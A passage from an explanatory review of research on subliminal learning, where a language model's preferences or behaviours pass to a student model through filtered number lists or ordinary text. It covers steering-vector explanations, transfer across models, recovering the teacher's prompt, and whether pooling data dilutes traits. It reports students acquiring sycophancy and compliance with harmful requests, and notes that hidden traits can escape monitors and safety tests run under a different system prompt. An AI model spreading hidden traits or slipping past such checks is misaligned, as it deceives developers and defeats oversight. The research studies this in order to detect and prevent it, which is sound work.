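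Schrodi and colleagues proposed a different carrier, which they call divergence tokens. These are the places in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. An owl teacher and a cat teacher might differ on only a few digits. According to later summaries of this work, transfer persisted after the researchers excluded entangled tokens from training, but Nief and colleagues report that it disappeared when the training loss ignored the divergence tokens. That makes sense statistically, because a token that both teachers are equally likely to write can't help identify which of them wrote the list. But this doesn't explain how learning a few digits changes a student's favourite animal.

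### A shared direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can push a model towards some behaviour by adding a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to its activations. Blank and colleagues argue that an owl prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the lists the teacher generates.

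If h stands for a model's activations, they define the two vectors as averages over many number requests x:

v_teacher = average of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)].

The vector v_teacher is the effect of the prompt on the base model, and the student's shift is the effect of fine-tuning. During training, the student's shift became increasingly aligned with v_teacher. For a control student trained on the neutral teacher's lists, the cosine between its shift and v_teacher stayed at about 0.1. Alignment alone doesn't show that the vectors cause the transfer, so Blank and colleagues added and removed each of them.

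| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v_teacher | Added while the base model wrote lists, with no trait prompt | Students trained on the lists acquired the trait |
| v_teacher | Removed while the prompted teacher wrote lists | Nearly all of the transfer disappeared |
| v_student | Added to the untrained base model | The base model expressed the trait much more often |
| v_student | Student's component along it reset to the base model's value | Over half of the trait behaviour disappeared |

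This helps to explain how meaningless data can transfer a preference. The vector that affects what a model says about animals also happens to affect which numbers it writes. The filter removes any mention of animals but leaves the effect on the numbers. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning the vector, which also changes its answers about animals.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the better v_teacher worked as a steering vector, the more strongly the student acquired the preference, with a correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the lists had an effect.

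However, v_student does not reproduce the whole effect, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that it does. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) disagree with them more directly in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers closely imitated the teacher's vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even when they acquired the preference just as strongly. Part of the disagreement could arise because Hadley and Gultepe derived their comparison vector from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the teacher's actual prompt. That would not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they trained a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's lists, so a single vector may describe prompted transfer well only in some models.

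### How much depends on the training method

Nief and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the rank of the LoRA adapter. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Higher ranks weakened the effect, and full fine-tuning removed it.

How often students showed the trait also depended on the system prompt. One group trained on a wolf-loving teacher's lists under Qwen's default system prompt. At rank 32, these students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the base model. A safety test with a different system prompt from the one in training could therefore miss the trait almost completely.

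Nief and colleagues may overstate their case in concluding that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA settings and context. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used steered teachers and found transfer under full fine-tuning as well. After searching for suitable settings, they also found it with plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result, and found transfer only with an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately. The original GPT-4.1 experiments don't settle the question, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

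### The fingerprint and the trait signal

Because the owl teacher and its control have the same weights, a fingerprint that identifies their checkpoint cannot separate them. The trait signal is the difference that the prompt makes while the weights stay the same. For an answer y to request x, it is

log P(y | x, owl prompt) − log P(y | x, no prompt),

with both probabilities computed by the same model.

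The two signals also seem to respond differently to shuffling. Sun and colleagues could still identify most chat models' answers after shuffling the words. Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers in a teacher's lists destroys the trait signal. The comparison is loose, since one result concerns prose and the other numbers, but it suggests that a dataset's generator could still be identifiable after the dataset can no longer transfer a trait.

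Reading the data doesn't reveal the trait either. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the lists by the teacher's trait. They also tried in-context learning, which puts the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method detected the traits reliably, and the researchers found no sign of them when they inspected many examples themselves.

The links between numbers and animals may have no meaning that a reader could work out. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the base model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, such as cats with the number nine because of their nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the noise made the change in preference 1.9 times larger in Gemma and 1.3 times larger in Llama.

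Statistical methods can sometimes detect a teacher model's trait when reading the data doesn't reveal it. Zur and colleagues could often tell which animal a dataset's teacher favored from the frequencies of entangled numbers, but this failed for some animals, including elephants. They first had to prompt the model to find out which numbers were entangled with which animals.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

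Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the prompt itself. Suppose a known model wrote the data under an unknown system prompt s\*. For any other prompt s, the model's average loss on the data is

L(s) = H + average of KL(P(· | x, s\*) ‖ P(· | x, s)).

H is the randomness of the teacher's answers and does not depend on s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The true prompt therefore gives the lowest possible loss. Hu and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, no other prompt does as well.

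The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled at temperature 1. Even then, nobody can try every possible prompt, so the paper's method, SALVE, searches for a good approximation. It first keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a "soft prompt", a sequence of 128 artificial token vectors, to lower the loss on the data. It then has the model repeat its system prompt in words. Since the answer is often generic or wrong, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions under which the model predicts the data best.

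Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The closest earlier method did so in 7 runs. Seven other methods never did, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples of the data. With SALVE's prompts, the model named the target animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the true prompts and 5% with Qwen's default prompt.

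SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that barely changed two Llama models' preferences under the usual training. These models did acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues either added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens. Trait transfer therefore depends on how the student trains as well as on the signal in the data.

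Real datasets often mix sources, so Hu and colleagues replaced part of the Qwen data with unrelated numbers, either random ones or ones the same model generated without the animal prompt. As the share of trait-bearing lists rose, students' preferences became stronger and SALVE named the animal more often. Both effects began at about the same share. When Qwen wrote all the lists in a mixture, naming it as the generator was correct for every list, even though only some carried the trait. These mixtures did not test pooling lists from different models.

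SALVE only partly identifies the generator at the finest level, checkpoint plus system prompt. It needs the weights of the model that wrote the data, so an investigator has to identify the checkpoint first or repeat the search for each candidate. It also recovers the gist of the prompt but not the exact wording. For the cat data, it returned a description of an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". Averaged over the four animals, the recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the true one.

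SALVE can also return a prompt when the generator had none. Hu and colleagues ran it on lists from steered teachers, and it sometimes identified the right animal, though less reliably.

In another test, a small model called OLMo-2-1B-Instruct scored existing answers instead of writing new ones. It was prompted to be sycophantic or malicious while scoring 740,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept the 25,000 pairs that best matched the prompt. For almost all the models tested, at least one SALVE run on the selected pairs found a prompt that reflected the trait. The trait came from the model used to select the data, so identifying the models that wrote the answers would not have revealed it.

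If only the student is available, its weights may reveal the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) present a method called weight lens that identified the trait of nearly every student they tested from that student's weights alone. They also found that an image generator drew the student's preferred animal more often when it used the student, rather than the original model, to interpret its text prompts.

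### When the student learns a related trait

Most experiments check only whether a student acquires the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured related traits as well. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they calculated

SL(z, z′) = average of log [P_student(z′) / P_base(z′)]

over ten questions, such as "What's your favorite color?" They did this for sets of 30 cities, animals or colours under 30 combinations of model, data and training method.

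In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The teacher's trait still came first in almost 25% of cases, well above the roughly 3% expected by chance with 30 possible answers. The answers that gained also tended to be related to the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

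In the clearest example, the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion. Early in training, the student's probabilities for "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "vermilion" all rose by similar amounts compared with a control student. By the end, "red" had gained 10.89 nats and "scarlet" 6.21, but "vermilion" had gained only 0.16, which made it about 17% more likely than in the control. A test for the teacher's exact favourite would therefore have found almost no transfer. These gains are relative to the control, so an answer with a large gain can still be rare. Zhao and Zhong also found frequent competition between traits when they ranked the final probabilities, although the details changed.

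They also tested which measurements predict this pattern. The effect of adding the teacher's prompt vector to the base model correlated with the transfer between traits at 0.35 to 0.81. Similarity in how two traits changed the teacher's number frequencies correlated at 0.28 to 0.72, while measures based on entangled numbers did much worse. These results fit the steering-vector account better than the entanglement account, but they don't show that the vectors caused the transfer.

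Zhao and Zhong found that related colours often shift the number frequencies in similar ways. This is also evidence against part of Hadley and Gultepe's explanation. They argue that the link between prompts and numbers is so close to random that similar prompts, such as one about lions and one about tigers, need not produce similar lists. The individual numbers can still be meaningless, but the lists seem to preserve some information about which traits resemble each other.

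This makes it harder to infer the teacher's prompt from the student. A student that has come to prefer red might have had a teacher prompted to love red, crimson or vermilion, and all three teachers could have had the same weights.

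## Whether transfer needs a shared origin

In nearly all the number-list experiments so far, the teacher and student started from the same weights. But developers often train on text from a model that somebody else built. They could identify risky datasets by the generator's name if traits pass only between models with a common base, but the name would be much less useful if traits pass between any two models.

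In their 2025 summary, Cloud and colleagues took the strict position that transfer "only occurs when the teacher and student share the same base model". Hadley and Gultepe support this by arguing that the links between preferences and numbers are almost random, so a student can trace the numbers back to the preference only if it has the same links as the teacher. Two models would share these links if they started from the same random weights. They would also share them if training on similar data produced the same links whatever the starting weights, but the argument assumes that it doesn't.

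### What two models can have in common

Besides their exact weights, a teacher and student can share initial weights, a training corpus, data order or a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and they can share some of these without the others.

| What teacher and student share | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| An earlier checkpoint | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably |
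| Initial weights and corpus, but not data order | variants of the small model Pythia-160M |
| Corpus and data order, but not initial weights | other variants of Pythia-160M |
| A similar tokenizer, but not corpus or architecture | Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B |

Family names are a poor guide to whether two models share an origin. Models of different sizes can't have the same initial weights, because their weight matrices have different shapes, and two generations of a family may have been pretrained separately. Conversely, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B counts as a relative of Qwen for this purpose, despite having DeepSeek in its name.

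### Pairs of large models

Cloud and colleagues tested several teacher-student pairs with number lists. Lists by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the favourite animal of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not of a Qwen2.5 student. Different GPT models did not influence each other either, except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, which would be consistent with transfer needing a shared origin. Each result averages at least five runs, each with a different animal. Some animal preferences transfer much better than others, so the average can rule out a large effect but could easily miss a rise of one or two percentage points.

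In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' activations. For ten traits (four animals and six emotions), they derived steering vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They then measured how much each vector helped its own model to predict text that one of the two models had written with the trait. If L is the model's loss on the text, the measure is

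(L without the vector − L with the vector) / (L without the vector).

A positive value means that the vector lowers a student's loss on the text, so training on that text favors learning the vector. Each model's vectors reliably lowered its loss on its own text. OLMo's vectors raised its loss on Qwen's number lists, so training an OLMo student on those lists would not favor learning them. Between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and its sibling OLMo-3-7B-Think, the vectors lowered loss in every combination.

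This test may miss some kinds of transfer, though. OLMo's vectors also did not change its loss on text in which Qwen openly expressed the traits, and a student could presumably learn a trait from such text.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A teacher based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which counted letters with 97.6% accuracy, answered general instructions unrelated to counting. A student with the same base gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting from these answers. The gain rose to 32.5 points when both models' adapters covered only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. The Nemotron result is clearly negative, but it covers only one pair of base models.

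*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a preference transferred weakly from one large model to another. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on the same million number lists, a hundred times the usual amount, all generated by a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but runs on 200,000 lists with two seeds per student showed the same gap between the students.

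### Varying one part of the history at a time

Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so these pairs can't show which shared property matters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models with known histories. Most were variants of Pythia-160M. The others included Pythia-410M and several OLMo models with about a billion weights each, pretrained on three different corpora.

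These models continue text but don't follow instructions, so the researchers measured a preference as the probability of an animal's name after openings such as "My favorite animal is the". They fine-tuned each teacher on similar sentences and had it continue lists of numbers. Each student then trained on 10,000 of its teacher's lists, using LoRA adapters. For each student, the researchers also trained a control with the same settings on lists that the teacher's base model wrote before fine-tuning.

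For most pairs of models, Tang and colleagues combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 student settings. They counted the students whose preference was stronger than every control's for the same pair. To see how many would do this by chance, they shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times. The table shows the share of students that beat every control and by how many percentage points those students exceeded their own matched controls.

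| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
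| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is far above chance. Among Pythia pairs with different initial weights and data orders, for example, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control, compared with 586 or fewer in 95% of the shuffles. Transfer therefore doesn't require the same initial weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture, which refutes the strict position for these models. This result also weakens Hadley and Gultepe's argument, because separate pretraining runs seem to produce some of the same links between animals and numbers.

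However, the effects are much smaller without a shared base. The medians in the table leave out students that failed to beat the controls, and the rows cover different sets of animals, so matched comparisons are a better guide to the size of the effect. For the dog preference in Pythia, students with the teacher's own base gained about 38 percentage points more than students that shared the teacher's initial weights but not its data order. Those students gained about 7 points more than students that shared neither. Sharing only the data order gave no detectable advantage over sharing neither. In OLMo, students with the teacher's own base gained 8 to 9 points more than the others, and sharing only the initial weights made no detectable difference.

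The teachers' lists were shorter than the controls', which could have skewed the comparison. Fine-tuning on short sentences taught the teachers to stop early, so a typical dog teacher wrote about two numbers per list, while control lists usually had ten. But you can't tell from a list's length which animal the teacher prefers. Tang and colleagues also checked nine other animals. In two cross-model cases, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points, and no other animal's rose by more than 0.1. "Dog" is already among these models' most common answers and might rise for other reasons, but preferences for cats, lions and pigs also transferred between models.

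The strongest cross-model effects in Pythia often came after extended training, up to 20 passes through the data, which damaged the students' general language ability. Transfer was statistically detectable much earlier, and the OLMo students showed hardly any damage. Still, the largest gains in the table are a poor guide to what a developer would see after ordinary fine-tuning.

Very small differences in pretraining can weaken transfer. The published Pythia variants that supposedly differed in initial weights turned out to have the same ones, so Tang and colleagues trained new variants. For comparison, they also repeated the pretraining of Pythia-160M with its original initial weights and data order, but on 8 processors instead of 32, which changes how rounding errors build up. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights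 and different data orders. Sharing a pretraining recipe therefore supports weaker transfer than sharing the pretrained weights.

### Good teachers and good students

Swapping the roles of teacher and student can change the result a great deal. One repeated version of Pythia-160M passed a preference for dogs strongly to two close relatives but acquired little from either. Tang and colleagues examined this by using checkpoints from different stages of the same pretraining run as teachers and students. If M is the transfer from teacher checkpoint t to student checkpoint s, a simple product fits well:

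M(t, s) ≈ a(t) × b(s),

where a measures how well a checkpoint teaches and b how readily it learns. This explained 85% to 97% of the variance in 13 sets of Pythia experiments. The two abilities develop at different times. Lists by teachers from step 85,000 of Pythia-160M's pretraining, for instance, had a stronger effect on later checkpoints than on the checkpoint from step 85,000 itself.

Weak transfer could falsely reassure a developer who tests a generator's data only on copies of that generator. The copies might learn poorly, and a different student could acquire more of the trait from the same data.

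### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues also tested *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. If S(v) and T(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v, training lowers

Σ S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)]

at each position. The prompts were openings of ordinary documents, and a filter excluded text that named an animal. The controls learned from a teacher fine-tuned on documents unrelated to animals.

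A preference for bears transferred from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Pythia and another OLMo model and from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the preference increased more than it did when the teacher shared the student's base. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a shared base hardly matters, because the trait wasn't hidden from the student in the same way. Although the text never mentioned bears, the loss at every position included the teacher's probability for "bear".

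Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared. Transfer between two copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply, but some remained. Most of the transfer between the different models therefore came from direct information about animals. An unlabelled dataset contains only sampled tokens, so the results on number lists are more relevant to it. On-policy distillation matters to developers who run the teacher themselves and so already know which model it is.

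### When the data are ordinary prose

Prose can carry associations that many models have learned, so a shared base model may matter less than it does for numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), draganover, Bhongade and colleagues found that positive sentiment towards Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan can pass between model families through normal-looking text. Hu and colleagues also say that traits can transfer across models when the requests cover a broad range of meanings.

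It is debatable whether this is still subliminal learning. In the online discussion of *subliminal learning across models*, a commenter called it "subtle generalization", arguing that a link such as the one between gold and Catholicism is not very weak. The commenter guessed that Claude Opus 4.5, with a little prompting, could name the promoted subject from the dataset more than 20% of the time, but nobody had measured this. The distinction matters for monitoring. If the text contains meaningful hints, a monitor built on any capable model might learn to find them. If the signal has meaning only for the teacher's own base model, a monitor built on a different one may be unable to detect it.

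### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Even a shared base model doesn't guarantee transfer. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, although it occurred in Qwen and Gemma under the same general procedure. How often a transferred trait appears can also depend on the system prompt. One group of Qwen students trained on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. At LoRA rank 8, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

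For students trained under the default prompt, much of the effect came from the word "Qwen". Switching the adapter on only at that word recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles, while switching it on everywhere else did not. The adapter had apparently learned to treat the word as a cue.

These results are better evidence that transfer is fragile than that LoRA causes it. In experiments with dog and lion preferences, Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of Pythia-160M on 10,000 lists. They found no transfer with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser, at any of eight learning rates, which agrees with Nief and colleagues. They did find transfer with plain gradient descent, though less than with LoRA. They also cite Lawrence Feng, who found transfer under full fine-tuning with far more than 10,000 examples.

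The learning rate may also explain part of the dispute over optimisers. With LoRA, plain gradient descent transferred the preferences at least as strongly as AdamW, but its best learning rate was several hundred times higher. Blank and colleagues could have missed the effect by testing rates that were too low. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the students that acquired a preference also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses rising by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token. A developer who trains all the weights can expect less transfer at typical settings, but can't rely on that choice to prevent it.

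### From numbers to pictures

Transfer across modalities, such as from text to images, is different from transfer across models. In the experiments by Amjith and colleagues, every teacher and student started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which processes both text and images. After training only on number lists, 53 of the 56 students represented unrelated pictures as more like pictures of their trait. For animals and colours, the average shift with 100,000 lists was 5.44% of the distance between pictures of the trait and pictures of similar things. With 10,000 lists, it was 0.81%.

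The effect on generated pictures also involves only one base model. When a cat student interpreted the prompt "My favorite cute creature", Qwen-Image drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Its image-making component had no further training, but it already relied on the model that had changed. A developer who knows that a student shares its generator's base should therefore also check any larger system that contains the student.

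A teacher's attitude doesn't always predict its student's, and the topic seems to transfer more reliably than the feeling about it. Students of a teacher prompted to hate cats named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. However, students of teachers hostile to owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites.

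### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how researchers measured transfer. Among Pythia students that beat every control despite having different initial weights and data order from their teacher, the median gain in the rate of naming an animal was 0.8 percentage points. If a student's true rate rose by that much, from 0.5% to 1.3%, and researchers sampled 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after, the difference would be slightly less than two standard errors. Tang and colleagues could detect such gains because they read the probabilities directly and trained thousands of students. The earlier experiments by Cloud and colleagues could detect only larger effects.

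Small models may also carry the signal in a simpler form. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' lists with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of same-model transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In larger chat models, related tests that shuffled the numbers removed most of the effect. Number lists may therefore not carry traits between large models as often as they do between small ones. The evidence for large models comes from a few pairs, with effects between zero and a few per cent.

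The results suggest that a shared base model strongly affects how much of a trait passes through sampled numbers, but that some of it can pass without one. The claim that transfer requires a shared base is false as a general rule, but it is a fair approximation for large models trained on number lists.

### What the generator's name tells a developer

If the generator and the student share a base model, there is reason to test the student for unwanted traits, but knowing which model generated the data doesn't show which traits to look for. The tests should include the system prompt used in training, and a good result would apply only to that student and training method.

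If the two base models are related, the risk depends on how. Transfer is probably substantial between models descended from the same checkpoint, as with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Sharing only initial weights led to moderately more transfer in Pythia and no detectable increase in OLMo. Commercial developers rarely publish enough about their models' histories to show which case applies, so an outsider may have to assume that possibly related models are closely related until tests show otherwise.

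If the teacher and student have unrelated base models, the developer has good reason to expect little transfer from number lists or other data with no meaningful link to the trait. The developer can't assume the same for prose, which can carry a trait through associations that both models have learned, or for training on the teacher's full output probabilities.

How precisely the generator must be identified depends on whether it comes from the student's model family. If the student is based on Llama, knowing that Claude wrote the data is usually enough to establish that the two models are unrelated. If the student is based on Qwen, knowing that some Qwen model wrote the data doesn't establish whether the two share a base, because the family contains many separately trained models. That requires identifying the generator's exact base, and attribution methods are worst at telling related models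 apart.

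## What pooling several generators does to a trait

A developer who can't tell which model wrote a dataset might pool training data from many generators, hoping that a trait found in only one of them will be too weak in the mixture to pass on.

### Three ways to mix data

People use "mixing" for three operations, which should affect a trait differently.

| Operation | Example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
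| Adding neutral data to one teacher's data | an owl-prompted model's number lists plus the same model's unprompted lists | a weaker preference for owls and no new preference |
| Pooling teachers that share a base but have different traits | lists by a panda teacher and an eagle teacher built on the same Qwen model | a weaker preference for each animal, but two preferences instead of one |
| Pooling different model families | an owl-prompted Qwen model's lists plus lists by Llama and Gemma | depends mainly on which of the families the student belongs to |

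Training on neutral lists from the student's own base model does not increase the student's preference for owls. It also moves the student back towards its original probabilities once the owl lists have started to change them.

Pooling teachers with different traits may spread the problem across several traits without reducing it. In one test, Narang and colleagues used one source whose answers all began with "Eagle:" and another whose answers all began with "Topaz:". A student that imitated the pool perfectly would use each prefix half the time, so every answer would still have a prefix. Ten teachers with ten different unwanted traits could similarly leave a student with a weak form of each, which is an improvement only if the weak forms are harmless.

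When the pooled generators come from different model families, trait transfer depends on the student's base model. Traits pass only weakly through number lists between unrelated large models, so Llama's and Gemma's lists should affect a Qwen student much as neutral data would.

Mixing doesn't dilute a trait that every source has and expresses in the same way. If all the pooled teachers flatter users, the combined data contain just as much flattery. This could easily happen with commercial chat models, whose developers train them for similar purposes.

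### The dilution argument

The case for pooling rests on four premises.

1. A teacher's trait changes the probabilities of the tokens it writes, and the student acquires the trait by learning those changes.
2. The other sources don't make the same changes, so the average change in the pool is smaller.
3. The student learns the average, not each source's habits separately.
4. A smaller change in the data produces a proportionally weaker trait.

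The first premise has good support. In Pythia, much of the transfer remained when Tang and colleagues kept only the number frequencies of a teacher's lists. In one case, the probability of the trait was 0.671 after training on the real lists, 0.617 after training on random draws with the same frequencies, and 0.025 in the control. Much less of the transfer remained in OLMo, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter there. This is consistent with the premise, because a trait can change a token's probability in some contexts and not in others.

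The second premise is less secure because Zhao and Zhong found that one teacher's lists can also strengthen related traits. If one teacher prefers red, another crimson and a third vermilion, pooling their lists might weaken the student's preference for each exact shade while all three still strengthen its preference for red in general. If Hadley and Gultepe were right that similar prompts need not produce similar lists, pooling would dilute related traits as well as unrelated ones, but Zhao and Zhong's colour results are a reason not to rely on that.

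The third premise fails if the context indicates which source the student is imitating. If one generator wrote all the maths answers and another wrote all the medical ones, few contexts have two sources to average, and the student can learn each generator's habits in its own subject. System prompts could have the same effect. If each source in a pool came with its own system prompt, a trait might survive under one prompt and be missed by tests that used the others. The wolf preference in the experiments of Nief and colleagues depended on the prompt in a similar way.

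The fourth premise is an empirical claim about how students respond to different doses of trait-bearing data. Before turning to the evidence, we work out what averaging does to the data.

### What averaging does to one token

Suppose the base model gives a token v probability π₀(v) in some context. Teacher A raises this to (1 + d)π₀(v), while teacher B leaves it unchanged. The arithmetic average is

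½[(1 + d)π₀(v) + π₀(v)] = (1 + d/2)π₀(v),

so half of A's increase remains. If A doubles a probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the average is 0.015.

Narang and colleagues derived this result while examining a proposed defence that penalises a student for moving away from any of its teachers. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. One order leads to the arithmetic average and the other to the geometric average, which multiplies the base probability by at least √(1 + d). For a doubled probability, this factor is at least 1.41, so under both averages a substantial part of the increase remains even though it appears in only one teacher.

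Ordinary training on pooled data also pushes the student toward the arithmetic average of the generators' probabilities. If A and B each supply half of the answers in a context, the student's loss there is lowest when its probability for every token is halfway between A's and B's.

The extension to more sources is simple arithmetic and does not come from the paper. If n sources contribute equally, k of them raise the token's probability by the factor 1 + d, and the rest leave it alone, the average multiplies the base probability by

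1 + kd/n.

If one of ten equally pooled sources doubles a token's probability, the pooled data shows a 10% increase. If all ten do (k = n), the full increase remains, so pooling can't remove a trait that every source shares. When the sources contribute unequally, k/n is replaced by the share of the data that comes from the k sources. Sources that don't change the token's probability only dilute the increase, while sources that lower the probability can also cancel part of it.

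A small increase can still be difficult to learn. When a change is small, learning it reduces the student's loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the change. In the pool of ten, the change is a tenth of its original size, so learning it reduces the loss by only about a hundredth as much. Random variation in a limited dataset can easily hide a signal that small.

### Why a student need not behave like the average

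The average describes the tokens in the training data, whereas researchers measure the trait in answers to other questions. For a very small training step, averaging does carry over from one to the other. Take n teachers that each started from the student's weights and made small changes d₁ to dₙ, and let J again be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the outputs. Extending the earlier one-step calculation, the overlap between the student's step and the first teacher's change is

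(η/n) [‖Jd₁‖² + Σ (Jd₁) · (Jdᵢ)],

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the other teachers. If their traits affect the outputs in unrelated ways, the sum is close to zero and the step has 1/n of its original overlap with the first teacher's change. Similar traits make the sum positive, and opposed traits make it negative.

Over a full training run, however, a change that adds up steadily inside the model can affect its answers unevenly. Suppose a student starts by naming owls 5% of the time, and training on the owl teacher's lists alone adds 5 to the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The rate rises to 89%, whereas half that shift would raise it to 39% and a tenth to 8%. If the full shift were 8 instead, the rate would reach 99%, and half the shift would still raise it to 74%. Mixing in an equal amount of neutral data could therefore remove most of a moderate preference but leave a very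 strong one largely intact.

Different models can also respond differently to the same kind of signal. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) steered teachers towards complying with harmful requests at varying strengths, then tested teachers and students on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Llama students complied with only 1% to 5% of the requests even when their teachers complied with as many as 45%. At the next steering level, the student's rate jumped to 25%. It reached 33% at the strongest level, but that figure is less reliable because 19% of the outputs were degenerate. Qwen students showed no clear threshold and took on a substantial part of the teacher's behaviour even under moderate steering.

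This experiment didn't vary the share of trait-bearing data. If a lower share has the same effect as a weaker teacher, pooling might push a Llama student below its threshold and prevent nearly all transfer, while a Qwen student would acquire a weaker version of the trait.

### Share and number of trait-bearing examples

A developer can lower the share of trait-bearing examples by adding other data, which leaves the number of trait-bearing examples unchanged, or by replacing some of them, which lowers the number too. Whether the number or the share matters more probably depends on how long training lasts. At first, each trait-bearing example pushes the student in the same direction regardless of what else is in the file, so the number matters. Once the student's probabilities have moved, the neutral examples start to push them back. A long run should bring the student close to the average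 of the pool, which depends on the share.

Hu and colleagues directly tested the effect of adding neutral data to one teacher's data. Students' preferences generally grew with the share of trait-bearing lists in the mixture. Eagles were an exception because some students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal. Every mixture had 10,000 lists, so halving the share of trait-bearing lists also halved their number, and the experiment can't show whether the smaller share or the smaller number weakened the preference.

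Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, varied only the number of training examples. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to agree with users' false statements and another to correct them. They then trained copies of the correcting model on between 100 and 8,000 lists of numbers written by the agreeing model. At about 250 lists, the measured rate of agreement jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and stayed near that level with more lists.

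This is weak evidence for a general threshold. GPT-2 is a very small model by current standards, and the judge was a program that scored how similar two texts were, so it could score a change in style as agreement. The students' data in this training also included nothing else, so the result doesn't show whether 250 lists would have the same effect among 10,000 neutral ones.

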